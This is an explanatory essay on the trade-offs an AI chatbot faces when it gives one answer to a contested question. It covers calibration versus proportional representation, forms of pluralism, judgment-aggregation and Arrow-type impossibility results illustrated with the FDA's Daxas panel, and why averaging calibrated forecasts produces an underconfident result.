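# Answering contested questions with a single AI response: trade-offs and impossibility results

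## What a single answer to a contested question is asked to do

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree about the facts, the values at stake, or both. People now put such questions to AI models, meaning chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text), and usually get one short reply. Users, developers and governments want that reply to state honestly how certain the answer is, give each view the weight it deserves, leave no view out, favour no side, be short, and answer the question.

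A friend who gives an opinion faces much the same demands, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives some reasons to treat a model's reply differently. Models are cheap to use and always available, so the way one model answers reaches many people. Readers also tend to treat polished, confident prose as final, whereas they might argue with a friend. And courts and public bodies that settle disputed terms have procedures, named authors and a route of appeal, which chatbots mostly lack.

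### Facts, values and mixtures

A dispute of fact has a true answer, whether or not anyone can establish it yet. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) collects 2,941 debatable questions and pairs each with several partial answers from different points of view. On whether birth order influences personality, one partial answer is that it has no lasting effect on broad personality traits, and another is that firstborns score higher on intelligence tests. Both can be true, so the two answers disagree less than they seem to. Other entries are harder to call informed disagreements. The points of view on how crop circles form, for example, include natural phenomena and visiting extraterrestrials. Somebody has to decide whose disagreement counts before a question can be classed as contested.

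In a dispute over values, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) gives the example of two students competing for one scholarship. One has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and the other has 8.7 and severe need. More research into the students would not help, because people differ over whether a scholarship should reward merit or relieve need.

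Most political questions combine several kinds of disagreement. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates values-driven questions ("do you favor carbon taxes?") from factual ones ("is climate change occurring?"). This distinction is useful, but the carbon tax question is also partly factual. Two people with identical values may disagree about the tax because only one of them expects it to reduce employment. People may also disagree about what a word means. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after someone picks one of these, borderline cases remain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies one reading of such a term without saying so. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its whole library catalogue to comply with a law against books that depict "sex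 acts".

Whether an AI's replies should vary from one run to the next depends on the kind of dispute. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) points out that such variation is an error when the question has a correct answer. If the aim is to represent a society fairly, however, giving the same reply every time is a fault because it erases minority positions. On a mixed question, both standards apply, but to different sentences of the same reply.

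### Six demands

Suppose someone asks 100 people about a policy. Sixty hold view A, 25 hold view B and 15 hold view C, and at most one of these views can be right. The table lists the demands people make of an answer about this policy and, for each demand, gives an answer that fails it.

| Demand | What it means | An answer that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Claims stated with a given confidence turn out true that share of the time | "A is 95 percent certain", from a model whose 95 percent claims come true 70 percent of the time |
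| Proportional representation | Each view gets space or weight matching its share of a stated population | One paragraph each for A, B and C |
| Coverage | The answer includes the reasonable views, whatever their support | "Some people hold A and others hold B" |
| Brevity | The answer stays within a length limit | Nine paragraphs for a user who wanted two sentences |
| Neutrality | The answer does not favour one side | "Sensible people hold A, though a few still cling to B" |
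| No refusal | The answer does not decline the question or deflect to another topic | "The policy took effect in March" |

Examples of poor calibration are easy to find. *RefusalBench* (2025) had models answer from supplied text and state how confident they were. The best-calibrated model, Claude-4-Sonnet, was right 68.5 percent of the time when it expressed 95 percent confidence. GPT-4.1's most confident answers were right 40.6 percent of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but evaluations of any model should measure the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

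A model can be unsure without refusing. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to a range of models, and Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 series hardly ever declined; they stated a lower confidence instead. Most refusals came on questions about looking up words in a text, and most of those had to do with copyright, not doubt. So a model's refusal rate does not show whether it is overconfident or cautious about the truth.

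Deflection counts as refusal because it also leaves the user without an answer. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call it avoidance. Their example is a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. They add that a more relevant deflection, such as stating only that the current share is 30 percent, may look like an endorsement of that share.

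Neutrality is the hardest of the six to define, because people test for it in different ways. Some check the wording for loaded terms and unequal treatment, some ask readers which side the answer seems to favour, and others ask people on each side whether they approve of the answer and compare the approval rates. Where a system gives verdicts, such as true or false, one can also check whether it is wrong equally often for both sides. An answer can pass one test and fail another. Stray and colleagues give the example of a refusal, which may show no slant and still win little approval from anyone.

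Adding a perspective to an answer makes it longer and harder to read, and may lower approval among other groups. Yet Stray and colleagues observe that one published coverage score always improves when an answer includes another perspective.

### Sixty percent support is not a sixty percent chance

An answer that gives A 60 percent of the weight can satisfy proportional representation and still be poorly calibrated, because calibration depends on how often claims come true rather than on how many people hold them.

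Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not put the chance of a flat Earth at 10 percent just because 10 percent of people believe in it. Their figures, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, are roughly 80 percent for round, 10 percent for flat and 10 percent for not sure.

That case is lopsided, and shares might track probabilities better where the evidence is less clear. Suppose A, B and C are predictions that the policy will lower rents, leave them unchanged or raise them. Across all questions on which 100 people split 60/25/15, the shares are calibrated only if the most popular view turns out true 60 percent of the time, the next 25 percent and the last 15 percent. That could happen, but nothing guarantees it.

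The share of people who hold a view can be far from the probability that it is true. Suppose the three views start out equally likely, and each person independently picks the true one with probability 0.4 and each false one with probability 0.3, which is barely better than guessing. The 60/25 split then favours A over B by a factor of (0.4/0.3) raised to the power 60 − 25, or about 24,000 to 1. View A would have a probability above 99.99 percent, although only 60 percent of the people hold it. If people don't form their views independently, the share can instead overstate the probability. For example, if all 60 got their view from one newspaper column, their agreement provides about as much evidence as the column alone.

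In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for large crowds whose members judge independently given the true answer. If the vote shares converge as the crowd grows, they approach calibration only if the crowd's average accuracy approaches 100%, which leaves almost no disagreement to report. Across 39 sets of human judgments on tasks such as labelling images and spotting toxic comments, vote shares were miscalibrated by about 12 percentage points on average and tended to understate the chance that the leading label was right. Opinions about a policy are probably much less independent than image labels, so neither the size nor the direction of that error should carry over.

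Researchers use "calibration" both for matching the truth and for matching the spread of judgments in a population, which obscures the difference. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argued in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority's label makes little sense on tasks where people inherently disagree. They proposed measures that compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human judgments. Wagner and Abend object that a model that copies the proportion of annotators who chose each label then counts as calibrated by definition, regardless of the truth. Much of this disagreement disappears if "calibration" refers only to matching the truth and "proportional representation" refers to matching a population.

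When A, B and C are value judgments, such as views on whether the policy is fair, no later event will show which was true. So calibration applies only to the factual claims around them, including the claim that 60 people in 100 hold A.

An answer can meet both demands by reporting, for example, that 60 percent of people expect rents to fall and that the evidence makes this about 30 percent likely. The demands can conflict when the answer has to reflect both opinion and evidence through a single feature, such as the order of the views, the space each gets, or the one view that a very short answer has room for.

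Proportional representation also requires choosing whose views to represent. Sixty of 100 residents may hold A when only 20 of 100 economists do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a good match with a whole population can hide large errors about its parts. In their hypothetical case, two groups of equal size support an option at 80 and 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50 percent right.

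### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect disagreement, and later work has largely kept its names for them.

Overton pluralism puts all the reasonable views into one answer, so an answer about the policy would describe A, B and C. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism fits the answer to a perspective, so a user who asks how the policy looks to a supporter of B gets a faithful account of B. Distributional pluralism is a property of many answers to the same question, which can differ each time a model is asked. A distributionally pluralistic model asked 100 times would give A about 60 times, B about 25 times and C about 15 times.

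The distributional form differs from the others for someone who asks only once. Over 100 conversations, its answers match the share of people who hold each view, but each user sees a single view, and about 15 of them see C with no hint that most people reject it. Wagner and Abend raise this objection. On the survey figures above, a model that samples its answers by popularity would confidently assert that the Earth is flat in roughly one conversation in ten. Even if every opinion were legitimate, each user would still miss the range of views that the sampling was supposed to represent. Wagner and Abend prefer one answer that reports the spread of belief along with the evidence.

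Current training already pushes models to cover more in a single response. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that the training which turns a raw language model into an assistant shifts it towards responses that each cover what several samples from the raw model would have contained, but that are also longer.

Overton pluralism also requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Because either condition is enough, a view on an unsettled question of fact could enter the window on popularity alone. They recognize the risk of false balance, where a weak view seems more credible because it appears beside a strong one, and suggest giving the support or certainty for each view. But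 support and certainty differ in the 60/25/15 case, so readers need to know which one they are being given.

### How to read an impossibility result

An impossibility result is a proof that stated conditions cannot all hold at once. The best known in this area are Arrow's theorem, on combining several people's rankings into one, and a family of theorems on the fairness of risk scores. Such a proof often needs only one case in which the conditions conflict, so it may not show how often they conflict or how close a method can come to satisfying them when they do. What the result means for a chatbot depends partly on whether its conditions apply to a written answer and how large the unavoidable failure is.

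Venugopal's scholarship case shows why the conditions need checking. Venugopal conjectures that when the information given leaves several answers open, no reply can follow from that information, avoid preferring a candidate without grounds, and also name a winner. The supporting argument is short and nearly true by definition, since naming a winner means preferring someone. Venugopal accepts that a written answer can instead be conditional, choosing the first student if the scholarship rewards merit and the second if it relieves need. The conflict arises only when somebody insists on one name. Conditional answers take more words, though, and a reply that covers six plausible criteria gets long.

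*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves that when a query makes a model's internal components contest a fact they hold in common, no way of combining their reports can be truthful, avoid unearned confidence, keep every relevant component contributing and give the best available answer all at once. The theorem concerns conflict between parts of a network, which a question that divides a country need not cause. It establishes excess confidence, relative to a stated way of counting what each component contributed, and Karpowicz is clear that this does not make the output false.

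Whether neutrality is possible depends on how it is defined. Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible because, among other things, the moderate position is itself a position and inaction favours the stronger side. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who held that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all be achieved together, and that neutrality of effect cannot be achieved even alone. These are serious arguments against neutrality of effect, but they do not apply to neutrality defined as equal approval, for which Stray and colleagues have something like a possibility result. Their result concerns the answers that cannot be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less. If these answers form a continuous range, and some please the first side more than the second while others do the reverse, then one of them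 pleases both equally, though the proof does not guarantee that it pleases either side very much.

Some impossibility results quantify the error they show to be unavoidable. Karpowicz cites a theorem by Kalai and Vempala on hallucination, the production of false or invented statements. Under this theorem, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If that share is 5 percent, the model must hallucinate at least 5 percent of the time. If it hallucinates 20 percent of the time, the theorem does not explain the other 15 percentage points.

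The same subtraction works on the policy. An answer with room for only one of the three views leaves out the views of at least 40 people in 100, and it reaches that minimum by choosing A. With room for two views, the minimum falls to 15. A one-view answer that picks C leaves out 85, of which 40 are due to the length limit and 45 to choosing C instead of A.

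## Three judges and one verdict

Choosing the most popular view can fail when a question has several linked parts, because the most popular answers to the parts may contradict each other.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what experts think of a new drug. Is it effective, is it safe, and should regulators approve it? Everyone agrees that regulators should approve a drug if and only if it is both effective and safe. The chatbot has the opinions of three experts.

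| | Effective? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert applies the rule correctly, but a chatbot that follows the majority in every column will say that the drug is effective and safe and that regulators should reject it.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Two of three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In their most extreme case, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will agree only if the danger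 is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different claim, so every claim has majority support, yet all three vote against the sacrifice.

Numerical estimates can conflict in the same way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median forecasts are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. The average forecasts are inconsistent too. A chatbot that quoted the three medians would therefore give inconsistent figures, even though each expert's own forecasts are consistent.

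A real case closely matches the drug example. In April 2010, 15 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered Daxas, a drug for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They voted 9–6 that it was effective, 9–6 that it was safe and 10–5 against approving it. In Vivo Blog (2010), which covers the drug industry, pointed out that nine members had voted no on effectiveness, safety or both. Approval would therefore have lost 9–6 if everyone had followed the rule. The tenth vote against came from Richard Honsinger, who thought the drug was safe and effective but wanted new drugs to be better than existing ones.

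Honsinger disagreed with the other members about the rule. Another member of the same committee had also disagreed with it a month earlier, voting that a different drug was neither effective nor safe but should be approved anyway because the disease was so terrible. Dietrich and List's framework can handle such disagreements by treating the rule as another question for the group to judge. But if most members accept the rule, the majority judgments on Daxas still contradict each other.

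### Why other voting rules fail too

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. In the drug example, P is "the drug is effective", Q is "the drug is safe", and "P and Q" amounts to approval.

Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts every claim or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows from the accepted claims). The group's judgments must have the same three properties, and the procedure that produces them must meet three conditions:

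- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a claim depends only on what individuals think of that claim, and depends on it in the same way for every claim.

No procedure can do all this, as the three experts show. Two accept that the drug is effective, two that it is safe, and two that regulators should reject it. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that claims with equal support must be treated alike. So the procedure has to accept all three claims or none.

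If the group accepts all three claims, it holds that the drug is effective and safe, which implies approval, but also that regulators should reject it. If the group accepts none of them, completeness requires it to favour approval, since it has not accepted rejection. But approval implies that the drug is effective, which the group has not accepted. The procedure fails in both cases, however many supporters a claim needs.

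For larger odd-sized groups, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. For even-sized groups, they use a case where approval and rejection have equal support.

The proof doesn't show how often the problem arises. Suppose each expert is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on effectiveness and safety. Majority voting then produces a contradiction about 9 percent of the time with three experts and close to 25 percent with very many. With three experts, a contradiction would be rarer if those who thought a drug was effective also tended to think it was safe.

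The inconsistency can also disappear. List and Pettit describe groups whose members can stand in a line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. If the number of people is odd, majority voting then matches the judgments of the person in the middle, which are consistent. Some political disagreements may come close to this when opinions on many issues follow a single left–right division.

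### Premises first or conclusion first

A chatbot that must give a verdict on the drug can take the majority opinion on effectiveness and on safety, then derive its verdict from those two answers. This premise-based procedure leads to approval and supplies reasons for it, but overrides the two experts who oppose approval. In the workplace example, it would impose a pay sacrifice that every employee rejects.

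The conclusion-based procedure counts only opinions on approval and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* notes, ignores opinions on the premises. The chatbot therefore recommends rejection. If the user asks why, the chatbot can't say that most experts think the drug is ineffective, or that most think it is unsafe, because both statements are false.

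List and Pettit observe that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Someone may be more confident that regulators should reject a drug linked to several deaths than they are in any general standard of safety, and may use that judgment to set the standard. The choice of which claims to treat as premises can decide the verdict, and a user who sees only the verdict won't know that anyone made that choice.

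Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose three experts judge effectiveness and safety independently, and each is right 70 percent of the time on each. If the drug is effective and safe, the premise-based procedure approves it 61 percent of the time and the conclusion-based one 49 percent. If the drug is effective but unsafe, the rates are 17 and 11 percent. So the better choice depends partly on how many bad drugs come up for approval and how much harm they do.

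Premise-based voting also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Expert 2, who thinks the drug is effective but unsafe, could get it rejected by claiming it is also ineffective.

The group could avoid the contradiction by setting a burden of proof. It would count the drug as effective only if all three experts say so, apply the same rule to safety and approval, and otherwise answer no. Its judgments would then be complete and consistent, but the chatbot would call the drug ineffective even when two of the three experts think it works. This violates systematicity, because all three experts must agree for the group to judge the drug effective, but only one is needed for it to judge the drug ineffective.

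Another way is to give up completeness. List and Pettit report that with k linked claims, a group never contradicts itself if it accepts only claims with more than (k − 1)/k support. For the three claims about effectiveness, safety and approval, that is more than two thirds. None of the Daxas panel's majorities reached the required 11 of 15 votes, so a chatbot that followed this rule would have given no verdict on any of the three questions.

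### Three options and a cycle

These problems do not arise with a single choice between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure that works for all combinations of votes, treats voters equally, treats the two options equally and responds to changes of mind in the right direction.

Adding a third option can bring the problem back. The Hospitalist reported that the FDA did approve Daxas in March 2011, but only for patients with severe disease and a history of flare-ups. Suppose three experts each rank three options for a drug, which are approving it for everyone, approving it with this kind of restriction, and rejecting it.

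| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Everyone | Severe cases | Reject |
| Expert 2 | Severe cases | Reject | Everyone |
| Expert 3 | Reject | Everyone | Severe cases |

Expert 3's ranking makes sense for someone who expects doctors to ignore the restriction and prescribe the drug to other patients without monitoring them. Two experts prefer approval for everyone to approval for severe cases, two prefer approval for severe cases to rejection, and two prefer rejection to approval for everyone. Because of this cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, two of the three experts will prefer the same alternative to whatever the chatbot recommends.

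Arrow's theorem shows that other methods of combining rankings have problems as well. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, state it for at least two people and at least three options. The group's ranking must cover every pair of options and must be transitive: if it puts x level with or above y, and y level with or above z, it must also put x level with or above z. There are four conditions:

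- **Universal domain:** the method works for every combination of individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

No method meets all four. List and Pettit show that neither their theorem nor Arrow's follows straightforwardly from the other. But statements such as "x is better than y" are judgments too, and Mongin explains in *Judgment Aggregation* (2017) that Dietrich and List used the theory of judgment aggregation to derive Arrow's theorem.

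Arrow's theorem is about whole rankings, but people who ask a chatbot for a recommendation usually want one option. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for methods that pick a single winner. Two such results are especially well known.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *Representative Social Choice* (2024) lists among the extensions of Arrow's theorem, concerns strategic voting. It covers methods that pick one winner from any combination of rankings, where at least three options can win. Every such method either has a dictator or sometimes lets a person get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

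The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem applies even when nobody votes strategically. It shows that, with three or more options and no ties in the individual rankings, only a dictatorship meets two requirements. The first is that an option everyone ranks first must win. The second, monotonicity, is that a winning option still wins after people change their rankings, as long as nobody moves it below an option it used to be above.

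A made-up panel of 15 shows both problems. Six members rank approval for everyone first, approval for severe cases only second, and rejection last. Five have the opposite ranking. The other four rank approval for severe cases first, rejection second, and approval for everyone last. If the option with the most first choices wins, the panel approves the drug for everyone, with six votes. But if the last four members claim that rejection is their first choice, rejection wins with nine votes, and they prefer that to approval for everyone. If those four really do come to rank rejection first, approval for everyone loses although nobody has moved it down, which violates monotonicity.

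Misreporting is probably a bigger concern when people post in bulk to change what chatbots say than when a chatbot draws on existing books and articles, since most of their authors weren't trying to influence it. Monotonicity can fail in either case.

### When the theorems apply to an AI's answer

Some researchers draw much stronger conclusions about AI from these theorems. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) suggests that Arrow's theorem can prove that no AI system can treat all its users and human supervisors equally. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training a model on human feedback that treats everyone who gives feedback equally.

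The Borda count, however, treats everyone equally. It gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it, and adds up the points. It also respects unanimous preferences and always produces a transitive ranking. But it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because opinions about rejection can change the order of the two forms of approval. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealized conditions, a standard way of training models on human preferences ranks responses as the Borda count does.

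But Mishra is right that the choice of rule matters. On the made-up panel of 15, counting first choices leads to approval for everyone, and the Borda count leads to approval for severe cases only. A runoff between the two options with the most first choices leads to rejection. Developers who collected identical opinions could therefore train models that give different recommendations, so Mishra wants them to disclose their voting rules.

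The theorems do apply when a user wants a chatbot to turn a group's opinions into a verdict. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel recommendation based on six review sources. The traveller wants a yes if and only if the hotel is well located and good value. All six sources agree that it costs no more than 80 euros a night, which the traveller counts as good value. They also give probabilities that it is well located and that reviewers recommend it.

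The median of their probabilities is 0.65 for a good location and 0.45 for a recommendation. If anything above 0.5 counts as a yes, the hotel is well located, good value and not recommended, which contradicts the traveller's rule. The averages are 0.57 and 0.55, which give a consistent yes. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the chatbot uses medians or averages, a choice the traveller is unlikely to have an opinion about.

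Asking experts for probabilities does not remove the problem if the group still has to answer yes or no. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (Wang and Kim, 2023) describes an impossibility result for groups that judge every logical combination of some set of claims. No procedure can work for all the probabilities people might give, handle each claim separately, accept whatever everyone is certain of, and still produce complete and consistent answers. If the group may leave some questions open but must treat everyone equally and accept what follows from its own judgments, it can accept only the claims that every member is certain of, and on a contested question there are very few of those.

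A chatbot can also weigh the evidence itself. If it reads the drug's trial results and concludes that the drug is probably unsafe, it isn't combining opinions, so the theorems of Arrow and of List and Pettit don't apply. It may still treat expert opinions as evidence and give more weight to experts with better records or independent data. Weighting experts this way violates anonymity, but it is a reasonable way to find out whether a drug works.

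A related contradiction can still appear if the chatbot turns its probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Suppose it gives the drug a 70 percent chance of being effective and a 70 percent chance of being safe, and the two are independent. The chance that the drug is both is 49 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the chatbot would answer that the drug is effective and that it is safe, but that it is not both. It can avoid this by stating the three probabilities instead, which are consistent.

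### Reporting a disagreement and resolving it

The chatbot could also report the disagreement without resolving it by telling the user, "Two of the three experts think the drug is effective and two think it is safe, but only one thinks it is both, so two oppose approval." This answer is consistent because its claims are about the experts, while the theorem concerns a group's judgments about the drug.

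A good report needs to say how many people accept both premises. The Daxas panel voted 9–6 that the drug was effective and 9–6 that it was safe, so anywhere from three to nine members could have accepted both. The Pink Sheet headline *Forest's Daxas Is Safe And Is Effective, But Not Both, Panel Finds* makes the panel sound confused. Fierce Biotech's *FDA panel rejects Forest, Nycomed drug Daxas for COPD* says that the panel "did vote 9-6 that the drug is safe and effective", which sounds as if nine members thought it was both, when only six did.

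Reporting a disagreement isn't always enough, because somebody may have to act. As FDA commissioner, Robert Califf proposed moving the agency's advisory panels away from what he called "gladiator votes" and towards discussion. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* describes an opioid meeting that showed the difficulties of this approach. A regulator has to decide whether to approve a drug, whatever its advisers say. A chatbot that describes their disagreement can leave the decision to the regulator, or to a patient and doctor, but doesn't make that decision any easier.

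A summary also partly resolves a contested question, because it has to select some views and put one of them first. Fierce Biotech opens with the vote against approval, while the Pink Sheet headline opens with the votes in the drug's favour, and readers may come away with different impressions of the same meeting.

Ordering views by their number of supporters can't create a cycle, since 60 is more than 25 and 25 is more than 15. But the order depends on how the chatbot divides up the views. If the 60 people who hold view A are split evenly between three versions of it, and the chatbot counts each version separately, each has 20 supporters and view B comes first with 25, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The chatbot, or whoever trained it, has to decide what counts as a single view on some basis other than the number of supporters.

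The theorems also apply again if people vote on which reply a chatbot should give, since a report of the disagreement is then one of the options. In Mishra's example, the three possible replies are that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. People's rankings of these replies could form a cycle, as the experts' rankings did with the drug. That would make it hard to choose a reply by vote, but a reply that accurately described the disagreement would still be consistent.

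So the objection shows that reports involve choices, but not that they must contradict themselves. Those choices matter most when the answer has to be very short. "Most experts oppose approval" and "Most experts think the drug is effective, and most think it is safe" are both true. Users will probably expect rejection if they see only the first sentence and approval if they see only the second. A chatbot with room for just one of them faces much the same choice as a court that must count votes on either the premises or the conclusion.

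## Averaging two calibrated forecasts

A chatbot that reports probabilities can avoid the contradictions of majority voting by averaging the experts' figures, because the averages are consistent if each expert's own probabilities are. Averaging also looks fair, because every expert gets the same weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. But the average can be badly calibrated even when every expert is perfectly calibrated.

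Suppose half of all new drugs of some kind work. Two experts run separate tests on each drug, and each test gives the right result 80 percent of the time, whether or not the drug works. The tests are conditionally independent, which means that among drugs that work, and likewise among drugs that don't, knowing one test's result doesn't help predict the other's. Each expert puts the chance that a drug works at 80 percent after a positive result and 20 percent after a negative one. Both experts are calibrated. The table shows what happens, on average, with 100 drugs.

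| Experts' forecasts | Drugs | Effective drugs | Average forecast | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80 percent | 34 | 32 | 80 percent | 94 percent |
| One 80 percent, one 20 percent | 32 | 16 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Both 20 percent | 34 | 2 | 20 percent | 6 percent |

Both tests come out positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the drug works and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it doesn't. So when both experts say 80 percent, the correct probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each expert says only 80 percent because a single test might be wrong. A second positive test makes it less likely that the first was wrong, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80 percent.

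Giving one expert more weight doesn't help, since any weighted average of 80 and 80 is 80. Adding experts can make the error larger. If six of ten such experts say 80 percent and four say 20 percent, the average is 56 percent. But the four negative tests cancel four of the positive ones, leaving two positive tests and a correct probability of 94 percent again. A chatbot that gives a verdict only when it is at least 90 percent sure would decline to give one if it used the average, even though the correct probability is high enough.

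### Why the average is underconfident

The drug example is an instance of a general result. *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (Hora, 2004) proves a version for forecasts of quantities such as next year's inflation. Such a forecast is calibrated if the outcome falls below its 10 percent mark 10 percent of the time, below its 50 percent mark half the time, and so on. If two different forecasts, expressed as probability densities, are both calibrated, any weighted average that gives some weight to each is miscalibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved a similar result in 2010 for events that either happen or don't. Their result applies to calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ, averaged with positive weights that add up to 1.

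To prove this for such events and equal weights, let p and q be the two forecasts, m their average, and Y a number that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If p is calibrated, pY and p² have the same long-run average, because Y averages p in the cases where the forecast is p. The same holds for q, so mY has the same average as (p² + q²)/2, which is larger than m² by (p − q)²/4. But if m were calibrated, mY and m² would have the same average. So m can be calibrated only if p and q never differ.

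Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended these results to any number of forecasts and showed that the averaged forecast is too wide. They look at where the outcome falls within a forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a calibrated forecast, these positions are spread evenly, with a variance of 1/12. The outcome's position in the averaged forecast is the average of its positions in the separate forecasts. Averaging positions that don't always coincide reduces their variance, so outcomes land near the middle of the averaged forecast too often.

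The size of the error depends on how much the experts disagree. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures it by comparing the error a forecast implies with its actual error. A forecast of p implies an average squared error of p(1 − p). For the 100 drugs, the averaged forecasts imply an error of 0.189, but their actual error is 0.131. The gap of 0.058 is twice the experts' disagreement, measured as their average squared distance from the averaged forecast. Each expert is 0.3 away from it on 32 of the drugs and matches it on the rest, which gives a disagreement of 0.029. Krüger proves that this relationship holds for a family of error measures, as long as the weights are fixed and each expert's implied error matches their actual error on average.

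Disagreement between the experts both raises the average's implied error and lowers its actual error. The average is miscalibrated but still more accurate than either expert alone, each of whom has an error of 0.160. The correct probabilities would have an error of 0.118. A developer who checked only accuracy would see averaging as an improvement and might not notice the underconfidence.

### When the experts are overconfident

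All these results assume that the experts are calibrated, and many aren't. Suppose each test is right only 65 percent of the time, but the experts still say 80 or 20 percent. When both say 80 percent, the drug works about 78 percent of the time, so the average is nearly calibrated even though each expert is far too confident.

Hora found the same effect in data from training exercises. Averaging the judgments of overconfident experts improved calibration quickly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. Since language models are often overconfident too, averaging the forecasts of several models might improve calibration. But models trained on similar text probably share many of their mistakes, and averaging can't remove an error they all make.

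Averaging also has a strong practical record. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and reports that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted average came third on yearly data. Forecasters call the success of simple averages the "forecast combination puzzle", because methods that estimate the best weights should in theory do better given enough data. Most of this research concerns forecasts of a single figure, such as next year's sales, so it is evidence that averages are accurate but provides little evidence on whether averaged probabilities are calibrated.

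### Other demands on a pooled probability

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one, and linear pooling is the technical name for taking a weighted average. The main theoretical argument for it comes from a theorem that Kevin McConway published in 1981 and that János Aczél and Carl Wagner had proved in a similar form a year earlier. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, state it for questions with at least three possible outcomes. Linear pooling is the only method that works for all combinations of consistent probabilities and meets two conditions:

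- **Eventwise independence:** the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that individuals give to that event.
- **Unanimity preservation:** if everyone has the same probabilities for everything, the pooled probabilities are the same too.

Eventwise independence closely resembles the systematicity condition that leads to contradictions in yes-or-no judgments, but rules for pooling probabilities can satisfy it. McConway showed that it is equivalent to requiring that an event's pooled probability stay the same when someone adds other events to the list of questions or removes them. This prevents people from manipulating the probability by changing the list. For example, the pooled chance of snow shouldn't change because somebody also asks about hail.

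The theorem implies that each expert's weight must be the same for every event. A chatbot therefore can't trust one economist more about falling rents and another more about rising rents, even if that seems natural. Suppose the first gives a 60 percent chance that rents will fall, and the second gives a 60 percent chance that they will rise. If the chatbot relied entirely on the first for the chance of a fall and on the second for the chance of a rise, its two probabilities would add up to 120 percent.

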